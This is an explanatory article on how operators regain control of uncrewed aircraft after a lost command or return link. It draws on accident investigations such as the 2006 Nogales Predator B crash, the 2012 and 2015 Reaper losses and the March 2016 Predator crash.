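# Regaining control of an uncrewed vehicle after its link is restored

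## What has to be settled when a link returns

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat or land vehicle with nobody on board. Its operator directs it over a radio or satellite link from a ground control station, which may be a room, a shipping container or a portable device. The link can fail because a hill blocks the signal, an antenna breaks or somebody at the station accidentally unplugs a cable. Designers plan for this by storing instructions on board, so that the vehicle keeps operating predictably until the link returns.

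When a link returns, the operator and vehicle have been out of contact for anywhere from a few seconds to several hours, and the operator may be wrong about who is in control, what the vehicle is doing and which orders still stand. Reacquisition is the process of regaining the vehicle, from the first restored signal to confirmed, stable control. Most of the evidence on how it goes wrong comes from aircraft, because air forces and aviation authorities publish accident reports.

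### Two channels and four states

The link to an uncrewed vehicle consists of two one-way channels. The command link, or uplink, carries orders from the operator to the vehicle. The return link, or downlink, carries the vehicle's position, condition and video back. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, uses a single term for both, the "command and control (C2) link", but either channel can fail while the other works. In *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, Shively, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) pointed out to an ICAO panel that a pilot who loses only the uplink may still receive instrument readings and hear the radio traffic around the aircraft.

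Two channels, each working or not, give four states.

| Command link | Return link | What the operator has | What the vehicle has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Controls that act, and a current picture of the result | Fresh commands |
| Works | Lost | Controls that still act, and a frozen or blank picture | Fresh commands, and often no sign that the operator cannot see |
| Lost | Works | Dead controls, and a current picture of the vehicle flying itself | No commands, only stored instructions |
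| Lost | Lost | Dead controls and no current picture | No commands, only stored instructions |

An operator cannot tell from a frozen screen whether the command link has also failed, and the vehicle behaves differently in each case. If commands are not arriving, it will eventually follow its stored instructions, a state known as lost link. If commands are still arriving, it keeps responding to the controls at the station, including any control that nobody remembers touching. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) calls this "commanded in the blind". The report covers a Predator, an armed surveillance aircraft, that crashed in March 2016 while its crew had control and did not know it.

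Crews can try to resolve the ambiguity by muting their command link. This should force a Predator onto its emergency mission, the stored route and settings it follows when the link is lost. (The larger, related Reaper has one too.) A crew tried this over Afghanistan in July 2011. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of the loss, their picture froze, data warnings appeared, and they muted the command link as the checklist required, but the aircraft never flew its emergency mission. Three minutes after the outage began, the crew asked air traffic control for a radar position and got none, which the investigators took as a possible sign that the aircraft was no longer airborne. Nobody ever found the wreckage. A silent return link could therefore mean that the aircraft is still under command, is flying itself home, or has already crashed.

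### What the vehicle does on its own

Commands are delayed even when the link is working properly. Alan Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, puts the delay at around 100 milliseconds for a command sent through a nearby ground antenna, and at a second or more for the round trip by satellite. An aircraft that needed constant manual correction would be very hard to fly with that delay, so virtually all remotely piloted aircraft carry automation that does the moment-to-moment flying while the pilot supervises. The same automation takes over when the link drops.

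Hobbs divides an outage into three stages. In the first, the aircraft keeps following the last command it received while an onboard timer runs. This delay keeps it from turning for home at every interruption, some of which last only milliseconds. In the second, the timer runs out and the aircraft starts its stored procedure, which may be a simple climb to regain the signal or a long route to a preset position. In the third, the link returns and control passes back to the pilot.

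The timer now appears in national rules. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Part 10F Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2024) defines a "lost C2 link decision time", the longest period for which the link may be too poor for the pilot to manage the flight safely before the link counts as lost. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *SD-ATELCOM Vol VI* (2025) is on the same subject, follows ICAO's own volume and applies from November 2026.

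Hobbs suggests that the right timer setting depends on where the aircraft is. Near an airport, the stored procedure may need to start after an outage of a few seconds, while elsewhere the aircraft may safely hold its planned path for much longer. One pilot told Hobbs's research team about an aircraft that kept turning for home, regaining the link and resuming its mission, burning fuel each time. The pilot set the timer to just under the length of the whole mission. This stopped the turning, but it also meant that any command might be the last for hours. A brief turn towards rising ground, for example, would end in a crash if the link dropped before the pilot could send the next command.

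The stored procedure also goes out of date. Pilots may need to refresh it as often as every ten minutes, because a route that was safe from one position can be lethal from another. One pilot described a procedure that was valid at the start of a flight but that nobody had updated since. If the link had failed, the aircraft would have tried to fly through terrain to reach its next waypoint. The next crew spotted the error when they took over.

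Systems differ in what they do when the link returns. The aircraft that kept turning for home resumed its mission by itself each time the signal came back. A small helicopter drone that crashed in Wales in March 2025 was less consistent. *Velos V3* (2026), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes several brief radio failures during the flight. After two of them, the error cleared and the drone continued along its route. After a later one, the error also cleared, but the drone headed for its preset rally point and began a landing sequence, until the pilot switched it back to automatic flight. The autopilot had changed to a setting called "loiter", which the control unit displayed as "rtl", the usual abbreviation for return to launch. The investigators attributed the crash to likely interference from a newly fitted transponder, not to the returning link. Still, a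 pilot on that flight could not have inferred from the link's return alone what the aircraft would do next.

### The order of the steps

Regaining control starts when the equipment detects a signal. The operator checks that the signal comes from the right vehicle, and the vehicle reports its state. The operator then sets the controls to match that state, takes authority, sends a first command, and confirms that it worked.

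A signal received in one direction does not show that the link works in the other, and a link that has just returned may drop again within seconds. Where a station can reach more than one aircraft, the operator also has to confirm which one it is connected to. Shively and colleagues raised this issue in connection with handover, the deliberate transfer of control from one operator, console or station to another. They asked how the receiving station can confirm that it has gained control, and that it has the correct aircraft. One possibility they suggested was to switch the aircraft's lights on and off, or move a control surface, and watch for the result.

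Operators have to check the vehicle's state before deciding whether to continue the mission. In one case that the U.S. Air Force investigated, a Reaper briefly lost its satellite return link. When the data came back, the pilot saw a battery warning and voltage readings which meant that the starter-generator had failed. The crew switched off what they could, programmed a route towards a second crew near an emergency airfield, and shut down the satellite link. By the time the second crew gained control, the battery was too low for a safe landing, and supervisors had them ditch the aircraft in the mountains. The original plan was no longer usable, and resuming the mission without checking the data would have wasted time the crew needed to respond to the failure.

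People tend to move levers and switches at the control station during an outage, and the controls stay where they are left. Hobbs warns that inputs made while the link was down must not cause sudden changes when it returns. His clearest example is a handover between two stations while the aircraft was on the ground, with no outage. The first station had the engine at idle and the parking brake on, while the second had the power at 80 per cent and the brake off. When control switched to the second station, the engine revved and the aircraft jumped its chocks.

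Some handovers between control stations also interrupt the link deliberately. In the style that Hobbs calls "break before you make", the first station shuts off its command link before the second establishes one, so nobody can command the aircraft for several seconds or longer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration ruled the practice out for future operations in civil airspace, though some systems were still using it when Hobbs wrote.

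All of this assumes that the vehicle waits for the checks before accepting commands. If it accepts commands as soon as it receives them, the operator has authority before doing the checks and may never do them. Whether it waits depends on its software rules for accepting commands, which vary from system to system.

### Modes, authority and four ways to fail

A mode is a setting of the control software that determines how the vehicle responds to a given input. Mode confusion arises when the operator believes the vehicle is in one mode but it is in another. For example, the Predator's ground control station has two consoles, and either can serve the pilot or the sensor operator, who works the camera. Each console has a lever that, as U.S. Air Force investigators explain, controls the camera's zoom in the sensor operator's set-up. In the pilot's set-up, the same lever is the throttle. If the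 lever is fully back when the console is switched from the sensor operator's role to the pilot's, it commands the engine to idle.

Control authority is the right to have one's commands obeyed at a given moment. ICAO's manual allows only one station to control an aircraft at a time, but people still need to be shown which station has control. Shively and colleagues wrote that when two consoles stand side by side and the system assigns control to one of them, there must be a clear indication of which. An operator can have authority without knowing it, or believe they still have it after it has passed to another station, and may get no warning in either case.

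Accidents and near misses when a link returns fall into several groups, and one accident may belong to more than one group. Some involve old commands. A stale command was right when the operator issued it but no longer fits the situation when it takes effect. A queued command is held in a buffer during the outage and reaches the vehicle when the link returns. Other accidents involve mismatched beliefs about which mode the vehicle is in. In a third group, the operator no longer knows where the vehicle is, what condition it is in or what surrounds it, and acts on information that the outage has made obsolete.

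In the last group, the pilot and the onboard software each do something sensible, but the combination wrecks the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a take-off during which the link failed and the aircraft began to follow its lost-link instructions. The signal then returned just long enough to deliver a rudder command that steered the aircraft towards the edge of the runway.

### A return that went well: the English Channel, January 2023

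On 17 January 2023 a Tekever AR5, a twin-engined aircraft with a wingspan of about seven metres, was flying over the English Channel in support of the UK Border Force. It had taken off at 05:38, according to the AAIB's *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2023), and was working inside a temporary danger area. Its main link ran through a satellite, and a second satellite channel from a different provider was on standby.

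At about 13:46 the satellite terminal logged out. The aircraft switched to its return-to-home mode and followed a route the operator had set in advance, staying inside the danger area. The investigators also describe it as flying a holding pattern, which fits the AR5's design. An AR5 can hold while it tries to reconnect, and if that fails it can follow a "rally route" to a safe location. At about 13:48 the backup channel came online and the pilot had control again. The AAIB calls the gap "several minutes", but the times it gives are only about two minutes apart.

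The pilot regained control after two minutes, but at first only through the backup link. The main satellite channel carries commands, instrument data and video, whereas the backup prioritises command and control and, according to the AAIB, "cannot transmit data". Taken literally, that would put the aircraft close to the command-only state while the backup was its only link, though the investigators do not record what the pilot could see on the screen. The pilot flew the aircraft back towards home to bring it within range of other links, and reset the satellite page at the control station. Direct radio, which reaches only three or four kilometres, and the 4G mobile network then provided additional links. The main satellite channel returned at about 14:16, half an hour after it had failed, and the aircraft landed at 15:21.

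The fault was in the satellite antenna, whose transmitting unit had reported errors. Its temperature had been normal, and a new cable did not fix the problem, so the operator replaced the whole antenna. The exact defect was still unknown when the AAIB published its report.

The outage was short and the aircraft followed its stored plan, which both helped this crew. The pilot sensibly began by using the poor link to get more links. The AAIB does not say how the pilot confirmed the aircraft's mode or tested that it was responding.

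Tekever, which built and operated the aircraft, announced that future AR5s will automatically switch on the satellite backup whenever fewer than two command links are available. An aircraft far from shore on a single satellite channel would then already have its second one running, so a failure like this one might cause no outage. This is a good safeguard against losing the link, but it doesn't help a pilot who has to retake control after both channels have failed.

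Another AR5 lost its link on 14 February 2025, this time because its ground control unit lost power. The AAIB (2025) reported that someone had disconnected a laptop and in doing so isolated the backup power supply, whose cables were poorly labelled. The aircraft flew a holding pattern until the crew established emergency communications and brought it back to base. The operator revised its procedures, corrected the wiring diagrams and labels, and fitted a longer-lasting backup supply.

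## Taking control with levers in the wrong position: Nogales in 2006 and later Reapers

Some of the best evidence on taking control with wrongly set levers comes from handovers rather than outages. In 2004, 2006, 2012 and 2015, control of a flying aircraft passed to a console or station whose levers were in the wrong position or wrongly calibrated, and three of the four aircraft crashed. Those three also lost their links, but only after the handover had gone wrong. The same danger exists when a link returns if someone has moved the levers during the outage.

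### The flight from Sierra Vista

On the night of 25 April 2006, a Predator B, which the Air Force calls the Reaper, was patrolling the Arizona border for US Customs and Border Protection. The agency owned the aircraft, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it under contract. It crashed at about 03:50, some ten nautical miles northwest of Nogales airport and within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The fullest account of the design problems is *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the agency from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

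The ground control station, at an army airfield in Sierra Vista, had two nearly identical consoles side by side. A General Atomics pilot flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could switch control to the second.

A logbook in the station recorded nine console lockups in three months, including two before take-off on the day of the flight. The usual fix was to turn the power off and on again. According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, which quotes the investigators' factual report, take-off was planned for 17:00 but was delayed because nobody could establish a link between the aircraft and the first console. After the last lockup before launch, maintenance staff swapped the main processor boards of the two consoles and let the flight go ahead. The NTSB criticised this because the swap might simply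 have moved the fault to the backup console.

The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A but only 27 on the Predator B, which has a different engine and more complicated engine controls. He had also missed 5 of the 32 training events required for the conversion, according to *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study by Carrigan, Long and colleagues. The border agency had approved him to fly only with an instructor in the station, but that night the instructor was in a building across the ramp.

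The pilot took over at 03:00. Shortly afterwards the first console locked up, and he decided to switch to the second. Each console has a "condition lever", whose function depends on whether that console is controlling the aircraft.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris wider |
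| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, which stops the engine | Locks the iris where it is |
| Back | Feathers the propeller (turns the blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag) | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually leave the lever in the middle. The checklist for a console lockup therefore requires the pilot to push the second console's lever forward before switching, so that it matches the first. The pilot told investigators that he had not consulted the checklist or matched the levers. When he switched, the second console's lever, which had been holding the camera's iris steady, closed the fuel valve and the engine stopped. Recorded data confirmed the lever's position.

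The flight manual also called for an avionics technician to take the camera operator's seat and help with the checklist. A technician was in the room but never took on that role. The pilot had first reacted to the lockup by ringing the instructor on a mobile phone.

### A stopped engine that looked like a frozen console

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was not holding its altitude, but he did not know why. On the first console, the head-up display shows engine readings, which turn red when they fall below normal. The second console does not usually show them there because a camera operator does not need them, and the pilot said that they were missing after the switch. A lower display showed engine data and fault messages, but they were mixed in with other highlighted warnings in no order of importance. Every fault also set off the same tone, so he could not tell from the sound that the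 engine had stopped.

One console had just frozen, and the pilot could not tell whether the other had frozen too. The system gave no fault message for a lockup, so pilots had to infer one from readings that updated slowly or not at all. With his head-up display blank, he also could not easily see whether his inputs were having any effect. The earlier lockup gave him a plausible but wrong explanation for why the aircraft would not hold altitude.

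Recorded data later showed that the second console was working. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. When the instructor reached the station, he saw almost immediately that the controls were in the wrong position.

### Why lost link did not save it

Before the instructor arrived, the pilot had shut down the ground transmitter to put the aircraft into lost link. According to Carrigan and colleagues, he expected it to climb back into radio line of sight. Telemetry and radar data showed that it began to fly its stored route, but the route required engine power. Without it, the aircraft sank below the ground antenna's line of sight, and every attempt to re-establish the link failed.

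The aircraft had a backup link through the Iridium satellites, which allowed limited control through autopilot settings when it was out of sight of the antenna. When the engine stopped, the aircraft switched to battery power and automatically shut down its satellite equipment to save electricity. It also had an automatic ignition system to restart a stopped engine, but Carrigan and colleagues found that this worked only while the aircraft was in contact with the satellite, so losing engine power also disabled the restart system.

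The onboard software could not reopen the fuel valve by itself either. Even if the satellite equipment had stayed on, the pilot could not have used it from the second console, where the satellite control was out of order, according to maintenance records. He had turned off the line-of-sight link, which was the only remaining way to restore the fuel and would have worked only while the aircraft stayed high enough.

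Cutting the command link helps only if the aircraft can fly its stored plan, and a pilot cannot judge whether it can without knowing the state of the engine.

The stored plan was also faulty. The NTSB found that one pilot had entered a lost-link altitude at take-off and had not raised it as the aircraft flew into areas that required a higher one. Carrigan and colleagues count this among the causes because a higher setting might have slowed the descent and given the crew more time. It probably would not have given them much, since an aircraft without an engine cannot hold any altitude.

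The aircraft's transponder also shut down to save the battery, so air traffic controllers could no longer identify the aircraft or read its altitude. They had reserved a block of airspace for the flight between 14,000 and 16,000 feet, but the aircraft glided below this block into unprotected airspace. The pilot did not report that it had left the block, and neither he nor the controllers declared an emergency.

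### What the investigators recommended

The NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007) gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the absence of the required instructor. It lists the unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's maintenance and the agency's weak oversight as factors. The probable cause does not mention the lever's double function.

The recommendations focus more on design. Of the 22, 17 are addressed to the border agency and five to the Federal Aviation Administration. The first is for the agency to have General Atomics modify the system to prevent inadvertent engine shutdowns. The second is to provide clear warnings of serious faults, including a stopped engine and a locked console, in order of urgency. Another is to provide a way to restart the engine during a lost-link flight without relying on line of sight. The agency was also to find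 and correct the causes of the lockups, and to have a backup pilot or equivalent readily available.

An earlier incident was evidence that the problem was larger than one poorly prepared pilot. In July 2004, 21 months before the Nogales crash, the US Coast Guard was operating an Altair, a General Atomics aircraft very similar to the Predator B, when its crew switched operating positions and the fuel was cut off. The crew restarted the engine. The NTSB cited the event as further evidence that giving one lever two functions was unsafe.

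The design change proposed after Nogales would block a transfer between the two consoles while their levers, including the condition lever, are in different positions. In October 2007 the NTSB could not assess whether it worked, because the border agency and General Atomics had not yet released the design details investigators had requested. It is unclear whether the change ever entered service on the agency's stations. Lever position also contributed to the Air Force's loss of a Predator in March 2016, which suggests that the Air Force's Predator stations had no effective block almost ten years after Nogales.

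### Reverse thrust in flight: 2012 and 2015

In the next two accidents, the throttle at the receiving station was wrongly calibrated, so a lever in a normal-looking position could send a dangerous command. Matching the levers would not have been enough to prevent either accident.

The same Air Force station can fly either a Predator or a Reaper, but technicians have to recalibrate the throttle when they change from one to the other. They made that change at a station in Nevada on 4 December 2012, the day before a training exercise. Afterwards, the throttle worked correctly at either end of its travel but commanded full reverse thrust everywhere in between. General Atomics later reproduced the fault and found that, to cause it, a technician would have had to hold the throttle fully forward during steps that required it fully back.

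Two pilots then had a chance to find the error. The mission pilot had asked a colleague to run the set-up checklists to give himself more time to prepare, but the colleague did not complete the throttle check. When the mission pilot arrived, he skipped the configuration checklist and went straight to the checklists for taking over the aircraft.

A launch crew flew the Reaper for almost an hour without trouble before handing it over at 01:59 UTC. The new crew flew it for another hour without noticing anything wrong. According to the U.S. Air Force report, the flight control software did not respond to the throttle while the autopilot was holding altitude. At 02:58 the pilot turned altitude hold off to begin a manual descent. When he pulled the throttle back to control his speed, the engine went into full reverse and the nose dropped to 15 degrees below the horizon.

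For about the next ten minutes, the fault came and went. The aircraft flew normally whenever the pilot turned altitude hold back on or pushed the throttle fully forward, which made the cause harder to find. A warning about engine power appeared, but the pilot, the sensor operator and the instructor in the station didn't recognise it. While trying to clear it, the pilot turned altitude hold off, which brought back the reverse thrust.

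The only direct indication of reverse thrust was the word "BETA" in small white letters at the side of the head-up display. The word appears as ordinary information because reverse thrust is common on the ground and around take-off and landing. Launch and recovery crews handle those phases, so mission crews rarely see it. The engine display showed thrust only from 0 to 100 per cent, with no negative values.

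The pilot thought the aircraft had made one of the nose drops without a command. He carried out the first step of the checklist for preventing a loss of control, and that step also switched off the stall protection. A few minutes later he eased the throttle back to 96 per cent. The aircraft slowed, stalled, lost its link and hit the ground less than a minute later.

The pilot in this accident was a qualified instructor with 885 hours on the Reaper. The colleague who had prepared the station was also an instructor and had almost 1,200 hours. Inexperience therefore does not explain this accident, though it might help to explain Nogales.

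The second Reaper was flying in the Middle East on 24 November 2015 when its starter-generator failed. That left it on battery power, 80 minutes from its home station and 20 minutes from an alternate. Air Force guidance required the crew to use the closer station. The aircraft reached it with enough battery for a safe landing, but the crew had to wait for a headquarters to arrange the transfer of control. The headquarters made contact at about 14:05 UTC, and the alternate station took control at about 14:32, at 14,000 feet.

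The original crew, still watching their displays, immediately saw the "beta" indication. Airspeed fell to around 75 knots, and the aircraft stalled and lost its link with the alternate station. The new crew typed a message asking the original crew to "take it back". According to the U.S. Air Force report, the aircraft lost about 8,000 feet in under a minute while nobody had control. The original crew then regained control by satellite at just above 6,000 feet.

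By then all three flight control assemblies, which make controlled flight possible, had failed. The crew could still steer the aircraft to some extent but could not land it, so the instructor pilot guided it into the ground in an unpopulated area. The alternate crew wrote that "all of our detent calibrations were set wrong", meaning they had not set up their station for a Reaper.

The evidence for the cause is thinner than in 2012. The wreckage was never recovered, and investigators could not interview the alternate crew. Investigators relied on the original crew's observations and the typed admission, though the immediate change to reverse thrust fits both. The original crew saw the indication as soon as it appeared, but within about a minute the aircraft could no longer be saved. A better warning might have helped at Nogales, where the aircraft was gliding and a restart was possible. In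 2015 it would probably have come too late, and the error had to be caught before the transfer.

### A checklist or a block in the software

The checklist is the simpler remedy, and it leaves the decision with the pilot. It already existed in these cases, but the pilot at Nogales did not open it. In 2012 a technician made a mistake in the calibration procedure, one pilot left a check incomplete, and another skipped the checklist because he thought the work was done. The 2012 investigators watched an experienced crew complete the whole preparation in a simulator in 13 minutes. That is a small delay before a planned handover, but a pilot whose console has just frozen may feel unable to take even two minutes.

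Carrigan and colleagues argue for a warning and a lockout that would stop a transfer when the controls do not match. They acknowledge that some people would prefer more training, but they think designers should expect operators to make mistakes. The Nogales evidence supports them, since the mismatch was simple enough for a computer to detect and two crews had now made that mistake.

However, a block also has drawbacks. A pilot switches consoles in flight because the first one has failed, and a frozen console may be unable to report its lever positions. Software that required the lever positions on both consoles to match could leave the aircraft with no working controls. The original crew in November 2015 also had to take the aircraft back within seconds, and it would have lost more height while they matched levers.

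A safer rule would compare the receiving console's commands with the state of the aircraft. If the engine is running in flight and the receiving console is about to close the fuel valve, the software should block the transfer until the pilot moves the lever or deliberately overrides the block. This check does not depend on the old console, and it could also work between distant stations if the receiving one already has the aircraft's data. The NTSB's first recommendation would allow such a rule, because the NTSB asked for an end to inadvertent shutdowns without specifying a method.

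The two Reaper cases show why the block should check commands as well as lever positions. In 2015 the alternate station put the aircraft into reverse thrust as soon as it took control. A check on the outgoing command would probably have stopped the transfer, but a comparison of lever positions could have allowed it, because the throttle may have been in the correct position.

Even a check on commands could have missed the 2012 fault. If the throttle was fully forward at the handover, the station would have sent a correct command and the software would have allowed the transfer. The error would still have surfaced an hour later, when the pilot turned altitude hold off and moved the lever. Someone had to complete the throttle check in the set-up checklist to find the error beforehand.

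## The crew that had control and did not know it: a Predator in March 2016

On 8 March 2016 a US Air Force crew in Nevada switched consoles after a freeze, as the Nogales pilot had done ten years earlier. In both cases, a lever that had controlled the camera now controlled the engine and was in the wrong position. This time the aircraft's return link also failed, so nobody in the station could see the lever's effect. The Predator descended for about a quarter of an hour under the crew's own commands, while they thought it was flying itself home, and hit the ground somewhere in US Central Command's region, which includes the Middle East.

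Nobody recovered the wreckage, and the U.S. Air Force did not appoint its investigator until January 2017. Investigators worked from logged data, radar, testimony and an analysis by General Atomics, and they estimated the time of impact.

### From the frozen console to the ground

The crew had waited out thunderstorms for most of their shift and took over the aircraft from a launch crew at about 14:15 UTC. It was climbing on a northwest heading with the autopilot's heading hold and airspeed hold engaged, neither of which holds altitude. An instructor then came into the station to observe. While discussing the right speed for the climb, the pilot and sensor operator forgot to update the emergency mission and flew past its waypoint. The pilot was correcting this when the first console locked up and both links failed at the same moment. The cause of the lockup was a software fault that certain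 sequences of selections on the head-up display can trigger.

| Time (UTC) | In the control station | The aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| About 14:54 | The first console freezes and both links fail | Receives no commands |
| 14:54 to 15:06 | The crew start one checklist, cannot complete its first step, and turn to another | Flies its emergency mission |
| About 15:06 | The pilot switches to the second console, and for five to seven seconds the display shows the aircraft heading south | Is in contact in both directions |
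| Seconds later | The picture disappears, and the instructor learns by phone that the satellite relay station has muted the signal | Receives no commands |
| Soon after | The instructor has the signal unmuted, but no picture returns | Receives commands, turns northwest and descends |
| 15:14 | The crew still believe it is flying home | Drops below radar coverage, heading northwest |
| About 15:21 | No picture | Probably hits the ground |

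For the first twelve minutes, the crew were right that neither link was working and that the Predator was flying its emergency mission. After the switch, they correctly saw the aircraft heading south on its stored route. But the screen could show its position only because the link had come back, and with a working command link, the second console could now take the aircraft off that route. The crew took this picture as reassurance that the Predator was safe and assumed it would stay on the route.

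The investigators do not explain why the satellite station muted the signal. The mute briefly returned the Predator to its emergency mission, the safest state available. The instructor asked the station to unmute the signal and kept troubleshooting. The command link came back but the return link did not, and the aircraft turned back to the northwest heading still set on the console.

The crew could not tell whether the aircraft was muted and flying home or following commands from a console whose throttle was at idle, because their display showed no position in either case. They reasoned that if no data was coming down, no commands were going up. That had been true for the previous twelve minutes, which probably made it harder to doubt.

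Information from radar could have corrected the crew. Controllers could see the aircraft, which was heading northwest, until 15:14, roughly eight minutes after the console switch. The investigators do not record anyone in the station asking which way it was going.

The muting appears in the body of the accident report but not in its executive summary or in Air Combat Command's press release, *MQ-1B Accident Investigation Released*. Anyone who reads only those two will not learn that somebody had briefly put the aircraft back on its stored route and that the instructor had asked for this to be reversed.

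### Why an idle throttle meant a descent

Drag constantly takes energy from an aircraft, and in level flight the engine replaces it. With the engine at idle, the aircraft has to lose speed or height. The Predator's autopilot was in airspeed hold, so it lowered the nose to keep the speed constant, and the aircraft descended for as long as the throttle stayed back.

The rate of descent is easy to estimate. In a steady glide with no thrust, the flight path slopes down at an angle whose tangent is drag divided by lift. When the slope is shallow, this gives:

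sink rate ≈ airspeed ÷ lift-to-drag ratio

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from the accident. At 36 metres per second and a lift-to-drag ratio of 15, the aircraft sinks at 36 ÷ 15 = 2.4 metres per second, or about 470 feet per minute, on a path less than four degrees below the horizontal. In the 15 minutes between the console switch and the probable impact, it would lose about 2,160 metres, or 7,100 feet.

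The speed is realistic, since the U.S. Air Force gives the Predator's cruising speed as 84 miles per hour, or about 37.5 metres per second. The ratio may be too high. A Predator that crashed in February 2016 was descending at 1,241 feet per minute at 66 knots, a ratio of between five and six, with its landing gear down and its engine at idle, although these readings came from a display that was already unreliable. The investigators of the March accident do not give the altitude at which the descent began, so the estimate cannot be checked against the actual flight.

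Airspeed hold kept the aircraft from slowing to a stall, so it could descend steadily to the ground. A pilot with instruments would have seen the altitude falling and pushed the throttle forward.

### Two checklists and two people in charge

The crew had two emergencies and a separate checklist for each. The pilot and sensor operator wanted to deal with the frozen console first because they thought regaining control was more urgent. The instructor directed them to the lost-link checklist instead. Its first step was to disable the command link, which they could not do from a frozen console. They went back to the console checklist and completed it at about 15:06. Neither checklist covered having both emergencies at once.

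The detour took time but probably did no harm, since the aircraft was flying its emergency mission throughout. The harm came because the console checklist omitted two steps, which were to match the second console's throttle to the first before switching and to make sure the command link was muted. The pilot at Nogales had not opened a checklist that included matching the consoles, whereas this crew completed theirs, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone had broken the rules.

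When a console froze, more experienced Predator pilots muted the aircraft first, then either reset the console or moved to a spare control station. The head of the investigation acknowledged that this went against the checklist but called it "clearly a better procedure". He thought clearer instructions would probably have led this crew to mute the aircraft too, but he does not explain how they could have done so from a console they had just been unable to use. The satellite relay station could mute the signal, as the phone call showed, so a usable checklist would need to tell crews to phone the station.

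The pilot had 74 hours on the Predator and had just finished his mission training. He expected the instructor to test his general knowledge, which made him anxious. When the console froze, he was unsure which of them was in charge, and he came to believe the instructor was now responsible for saving the aircraft. The instructor had just over 1,000 hours on the type, though only 5.4 in the previous month. He thought he was there to be "hands-off" and that the pilot was in complete control.

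Although he did not think he was running the flight, he chose the order of the checklists and asked the satellite station to restore the signal. That request put the aircraft back under the console's command. The pilot formally in command was relying on him for direction.

ICAO's *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, which covers civil flying, recommends that operators record when command passes from one remote pilot to another and who the pilots are. It also sets out a briefing for a pilot who relieves another at the same station, including any faults and how the link is configured. These procedures are for transfers that the people involved know are taking place. In this case nobody had decided to make a transfer. The doubt about who had control arose because an instructor was giving directions during an emergency, and the crew could have asked aloud in a few seconds.

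### What the board decided, and the encryption keys

The board used the standard of a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. It found that the cause was the loss of the return link with no "reasonably discernable indication" that the command link was still transmitting, combined with the idle throttle and the airspeed hold. It also found that the inadequate checklists contributed, as did the confusion, which the instructor's unscheduled presence had increased.

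General Atomics reported that the second console held the wrong encryption keys and that this was the most likely reason the return link, and with it the picture, was lost. The board accepted that the keys might explain the loss but did not count them as a contributing factor. It argued that crews lost the return link too often for the loss to realistically be a significant factor, and that the only evidence for the keys was the manufacturer's report.

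The argument from frequency is weak, because a common failure can still contribute to an accident, and the board's own statement of the cause begins with this one. A better reason to doubt the explanation, which the board does not raise, is that the second console received data for five to seven seconds after the switch. That is hard to explain if the keys were wrong from the start.

If crews often lost the return link, they must have known the risk of commanding an aircraft they could not see, but the board found that the station gave this crew no usable sign of that risk. No indicator could be complete, because the station can detect whether it is transmitting commands but needs the return link to confirm that the aircraft is receiving them. A warning could still have stated that the station was sending commands without getting a reply, and that the crew should assume the aircraft was obeying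 them. This would have directly challenged the crew's belief that they had no control.

### The opposite mistake five weeks earlier

On 2 February 2016, another Predator had crashed while its command link worked and its return link was failing. A landing crew took control at 23:13:50 UTC because the aircraft was returning early with a suspected engine fault. The turbocharger was underperforming, but the U.S. Air Force found that the engine still had enough power to hold 10,000 feet. The pilot began a descent, lowered the landing gear and selected the landing configuration, which switches off the autopilot's stall protection.

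At 23:20:13 the video began to break up and the clock on the head-up display froze intermittently. Twenty seconds later the pilot said they had lost the link. The sensor operator tested the camera and found he could still control it, so at least some commands were reaching the aircraft.

The Air Force had a checklist for losing the return link above 2,000 feet. Following it would have cut the command link and put the aircraft on its emergency mission, but the pilot did not use it. The investigators believed the engine trouble had distracted him and that he feared the aircraft could not stay up long enough to clear a populated area on the way to its emergency orbit. He kept flying with an intermittent display.

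At 23:21:10 the sensor operator said that the aircraft was in a stall. The correct response was to lower the nose or accelerate. Instead, with the engine at idle, the pilot commanded a large left rudder and left roll input, and at 23:21:52 the aircraft began to roll and yaw into a spin. He then told the sensor operator to switch off the ground antenna so that the aircraft could recover itself. He had said the link was lost almost a minute and a half earlier. The aircraft hit a field at about 23:22:52.

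The February pilot had more than 1,100 hours on the Predator, about 15 times as many as the March pilot. The March crew left the throttle where it was because they believed no commands were getting through. The February crew had evidence that commands were getting through, and the pilot sent harmful ones because he could not see properly what the aircraft was doing. The board in the February case believed that following the checklist would have given the crew time to restore the link and recover the aircraft.

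### Would muting have saved them?

The obvious remedy is to keep the command link muted until the crew have confirmed the return link. It suits the March accident well, because the Predator was healthy and had flown its emergency mission for twelve minutes before the console switch, and nothing suggests that it would have stopped doing so. The stored plan was slightly out of date because the crew had flown past the waypoint they meant to update, but the investigators do not describe the route as unsafe.

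However, the rule works only if the aircraft keeps transmitting during the mute and the station can receive the signal. The report first describes muting as cutting off only the command link, but its statement of opinion says that the brief mute "terminated all datalink" to the aircraft. If muting also stopped the picture, a crew that waited for a picture before unmuting could wait until the fuel ran out.

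Where that is not possible, the crew eventually have to unmute without a picture. They should first set the controls so that the aircraft will be safe if it responds to them, with enough power for level flight and a setting that holds altitude. The board wanted crews to match the throttle as well as mute the link. A matched throttle protects the aircraft if somebody restores the command link too early, as happened in March.

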